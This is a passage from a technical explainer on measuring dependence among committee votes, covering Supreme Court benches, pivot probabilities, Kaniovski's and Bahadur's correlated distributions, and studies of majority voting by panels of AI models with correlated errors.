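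The sociologist James Coleman's equivalent number of independent voters is π(1 − π)/s², where π is the average yes probability and s² is the variance of the share of yes votes. If every pair of the n votes has correlation c, it is n/(1 + (n − 1)c). The measure compares the votes with a binomial, so it doesn't account for differences between the justices' yes rates, but these differences are too small to matter much here. For the Warren bench, the variance of the number of yes votes under independence, Σ p_i(1 − p_i), is 2.03, and the binomial variance is 2.10.

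The last row gives the chance that a justice's vote decides the case, calculated separately for the justice's yes votes and no votes and then averaged with equal weights. Every value is below 0.273, the value for nine coin flippers. Unequal yes rates can't account for this. With the Warren justices' own rates, the Poisson-binomial distribution gives Justice Black a pivot probability of 0.210, but his measured value is 0.009.

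Fisher's exact test rejected independence for 101 of the 108 pairs. Most of the correlations are positive. *Strong consensus on US Supreme Court spans a century* (2017) found only two negative correlations among 248 pairs of justices, both involving William O. Douglas. Kaniovski and Leech report three slightly negative correlations on the Burger bench alone, the lowest being −0.13 for Marshall and Rehnquist, so the number of negative correlations depends on how one selects and codes the cases.

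### Cases of varying difficulty

Votes can be correlated even when no member influences another. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the running committee's probabilities are all 0.1 higher on half of motions and 0.1 lower on the other half. Votes are independent within each half, but over the whole record a yes from one member makes it more likely that the motion was one of the popular ones, so every pair of votes has a covariance of 0.01. The variance of the total is then 1.15, compared with 0.95 under independence, a ratio of 1.21. Detecting this reliably would take roughly 300 cases.

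The remedy is to sort the cases into groups of similar difficulty and run the test within each group. If the ratio falls to about 1, the Poisson-binomial distribution is still usable within each group. For a jury, the test must also separate the cases by the right answer, or use correct votes instead of yes votes.

Ignoring differences in difficulty between questions can lead to false conclusions about committee size. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, studies majorities of repeated answers from one AI model, where the answers to a question are independent but share that question's success probability. In one example, the probability is 0.8 for 60% of questions and 0.3 for the rest, so a single answer is right 60% of the time. The majority's accuracy rises to 0.624 with three answers and 0.630 with five. It then declines towards 0.6, because a large majority is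 almost always right on the first kind of question and almost always wrong on the second. A binomial with p = 0.6 would give 0.683 for five answers and nearly 1 for thousands.

Liu also shows that recording J answers per question determines the accuracy of a majority vote among any odd number of answers up to J. Without further assumptions, it does not determine the accuracy of votes among more than J answers, however many questions the record contains.

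### Fitting a distribution to correlated votes

If dependence remains after grouping the cases, the probabilities of coalitions are no longer products. A long record can supply them directly, but most records are too short, since nine members can produce 512 patterns of votes. In *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power*, Kaniovski builds a complete distribution from the yes probabilities p_i and the correlations c_ij. Each pair must satisfy

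P(i and j both vote yes) = p_i p_j + c_ij √(p_i(1 − p_i) p_j(1 − p_j))

You can estimate c_ij from a voting record by putting the observed frequency on the left side of the equation and solving for it. Members with different yes rates can't reach a correlation of 1. For example, the members with yes rates of 0.9 and 0.5 would have a correlation of only 0.33 even if the first voted yes every time the second did.

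These conditions are not enough to fix the distribution. Nine members have 46 equations (nine yes rates, 36 pairs, and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1) for 512 unknowns. Even three members have seven equations for eight unknowns. Consider three jurors with competence 0.7 and a correlation of 0.52 between any two:

| Correct votes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
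| First jury | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Second jury | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

If the jurors were independent, the majority would be right with probability 0.784, so positive correlation can make a majority more accurate or less. The first jury comes from *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, which uses it to make this point. Each member's pivot probability is 0.2 in both juries, because in a jury of three it is the chance that the other two disagree. In larger committees, the pairwise correlations do not determine the pivot probability either.

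Kaniovski chooses the distribution that satisfies the equations and is closest to the independent one, measured by the sum of squared differences over all patterns. In his first example, four members need three yes votes to pass a motion, and the first member votes independently of the others. If the other three vote yes or no independently with equal probability, exactly two of them vote yes with probability 0.375. A correlation of 0.2 among the three lowers this to 0.300, and a correlation of −0.2 raises it to 0.450. In a second example, members with 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes need six votes to pass a motion. Positive correlations lower their pivot probabilities from 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0 to 0.70, 0.225, 0.225 and 0.

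If the 0.9 member of the running committee votes independently and each pair of the other four has a correlation of 0.1, Kaniovski's method gives the 0.9 member a pivot probability of 0.256, compared with 0.320 when all five vote independently.

If everybody else has the same p and every pair the same correlation c, there is a formula. For simple majority with m other members, m even, the pivot probability is

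C(m, m/2) × { [p(1 − p)]^(m/2) − 2^(1 − m) p(1 − p) c m }

Kaniovski uses it to calculate how much the Banzhaf measure, which assumes coin flips, overstates the chance of being decisive. With c = 0, the relative error is 1 − [4p(1 − p)]^(m/2), a polynomial in the deviation of p from one half. With p = 1/2, it is cm/2, which is linear in the correlation. (With an even number of members, a p slightly above one half can raise the pivot probability.) He regards the error from p as more serious. But for a committee of five (m = 4), his formulas give an error of 8% for p = 0.6 and 20% for c = 0.1. When p and c deviate by the same amount from one half and zero, the error from p is larger only if that amount exceeds about 0.3.

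The formula also works only for small correlations. At p = 1/2, it gives a pivot probability of zero when c = 2/m and a negative one when c is larger. For nine members the limit is 0.25, and the Supreme Court's average correlations are all higher. Kaniovski's version of the square-root law for correlated votes has the same limit, so it can't be applied to a constituency of a million if the correlation exceeds 0.000002. For higher correlations, a computer has to solve the least-squares problem with the constraint that no probability is negative.

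Other distributions are just as consistent with the correlations. Kaniovski (2013), in *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications to Voting Theory*, uses a formula by Raghu Raj Bahadur that adds terms for correlations among two, three and more votes to the independent distribution. Keeping only the pair terms means that each pair changes the probability of k yes votes by the pair's covariance times D(k), the second difference of the distribution of everyone else's votes. Positive correlation therefore lowers the probability of totals near the peak and raises it in the tails, which is the opposite of what unequal probabilities do. For the 0.9 member in the example above, this approximation gives 0.271 instead of 0.256.

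The methods can disagree about whether correlation raises or lowers the pivot probability. Suppose a member has eight colleagues who each vote yes with probability 0.8, with a correlation of 0.03 between any two votes. The chance that they split four to four is 0.046 under independence, 0.025 by least squares and 0.059 by Bahadur's formula. A shared probability drawn from a beta distribution gives 0.057. With 100 coin flippers and a correlation of 0.01, least squares gives a tie probability of 0.040, compared with 0.057 from the bell curve. The least-squares distribution of the vote total has two peaks, near 45 and 55. Few real committees would behave like that, so the shared-probability model is more natural when the correlation comes from a common cause. Least squares is most useful for small correlations of different sizes.

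Physicists favour a third choice, which is to take the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that match the voters' pairwise correlations. This distribution adds the least structure beyond those correlations. *Statistical mechanics of the US Supreme Court* (2013) fits such a model to the Rehnquist court. If the justices had voted independently, only about 1% of decisions would have been unanimous, and five to four would have been the most common split. The fitted model accounts for the Court's actual tendency towards unanimity using only the pairwise correlations.

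If only the common probability p is known, the pivot probability under simple majority with an odd number of members can range from 0 to 2 × min(p, 1 − p), according to Kaniovski's 2013 slides. For p = 0.7, the upper limit is 0.6. In *Measuring voting power in games with correlated votes using Bahadur's parametrisation*, Kaniovski and Das (2015) simulated all voting games with up to six players. When votes were positively correlated, both the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik measures tended to overstate the chance of being decisive, but Shapley–Shubik was usually closer.

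### Panels of AI models

AI models are convenient for these checks because they can vote on thousands of questions with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, the models' separate error rates would give about 29 items with no errors and about a 4% chance of even one item with nine errors.

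The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent voters. The Burger bench had almost the same correlation and was equivalent to 2.21 independent justices. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. If the votes had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel.

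Kohli also tested whether differences in item difficulty explained the correlation, measuring difficulty by disagreement among the 100 people. Shuffling the errors within groups of items of similar difficulty left an average correlation of only 0.060. Difficulty accounted for 6.8% of the gap between actual accuracy and the accuracy expected under independence, or 13.5% with ten groups instead of three. This rules out difficulty for people as the main cause, but some items could still be hard for language models in particular, which would look exactly like shared errors.

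You can check agreement without knowing any right answers. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* compares how often a panel splits, with at least two votes on each side, to how often independent advisers would. If the advisers differ in accuracy, the Poisson-binomial distribution gives the rate for independent advisers. For the running committee, the chance of a split is 0.1274 + 0.3274 = 0.455. Under the earlier shared draw with the same average probability, it is 0.392.

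A panel has a "dissent deficit" if it splits less often than independent advisers would. In the paper's simulations, 14 independent advisers with accuracy 0.7 split on 95% of questions. They split on 82.5% when a hidden common factor gave their scores a correlation of 0.2, and on 63% when the correlation was 0.5. But varying difficulty can also make splits less common. If half the questions have a success probability of 0.51 and half have 0.89, independent advisers split on only 73%. Dependent panels don't always have a deficit either, and the paper gives an example of four positively correlated advisers who split more often than independent ones. The paper does not apply the test to a real panel, and its procedure still needs an estimate of the advisers' accuracy, usually from questions with known answers.

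Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, asked a more practical question, which is how much the independence assumption costs when choosing a quota. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks:

- deciding whether evidence supports a claim (400 items)
- checking solutions to mathematics problems, half of them with a planted arithmetic error (400)
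- reviewing computer programs, 157 of them with a bug that failed the official tests (357)
- distinguishing true answers from common misconceptions (400)

Each model voted to approve or reject every item, once in its most predictable setting and three times with some randomness. Li and Hai estimated each model's chance of approval and the correlations between models, separately for good and bad items. The correlations are between hidden scores, where a model approves an item if its score passes a cutoff, so they are higher than the correlations between the votes themselves. For openly available models from different families, these correlations averaged 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Repeated votes from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three such votes was hardly better than a single vote.

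When voters' errors are correlated, adding voters cannot reduce the majority's error to zero. If each model is right with probability p and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the majority's error approaches Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ) as the committee grows. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this limit is 0.139, compared with 0.2 for one model.

Li and Hai estimated everything from the odd-numbered items and tested the predictions on the even-numbered ones. The loss was the share of good items rejected plus κ times the share of bad items approved, with κ between 0.25 and 4. The independence model, which uses one Poisson-binomial distribution for good items and another for bad ones, predicted the losses of committees of three to nine voters with an R² of 0.840. Adding all the correlations raised the R² to 0.967.

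| Quota | Average loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Best quota if votes were independent | 52.50 |
| Best quota with estimated correlations | 50.77 |

About four fifths of the improvement came from choosing a quota that reflects how serious each of the two errors is, which requires only the Poisson-binomial distribution. The rest came from modelling dependence, although this changed the chosen quota in 41% of cases. The result suggests that assuming independence works better for choosing a quota than for predicting how often the committee will be wrong. It comes from four benchmarks and one set of models, and the estimation and test items came from the same benchmarks.

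### A checklist

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A standard error above about 0.05 for some p_i | Short record | Report a range for the pivot probability, using H for each colleague |
| Results change greatly when all p_i move together | Shared uncertainty | Average over plausible common shifts |
| Estimated δ no larger than 1/m | Members may not differ at all | Use the average probability |
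| Variance ratio above 1 overall but near 1 within groups of similar cases | Varying difficulty | Compute the distribution for each group, then average |
| Variance ratio above 1 within groups too | Common information, party loyalty or shared errors | Use observed frequencies if the record is long, and otherwise compare at least two fitted distributions |
| Variance ratio near 1, but some pairs strongly correlated or some totals missing | Opposing blocs | Treat each bloc as one member with several votes |
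| Variance ratio below 1 | Rivalry or deliberate balancing | Look for negatively correlated pairs, since close votes may be more common than calculated |
| Too many unanimous votes, some of them wrong | Shared errors | Add members with different information, not more of the same kind |
| A member votes differently in close cases | Strategic voting | Estimate that member's p_i from close cases |
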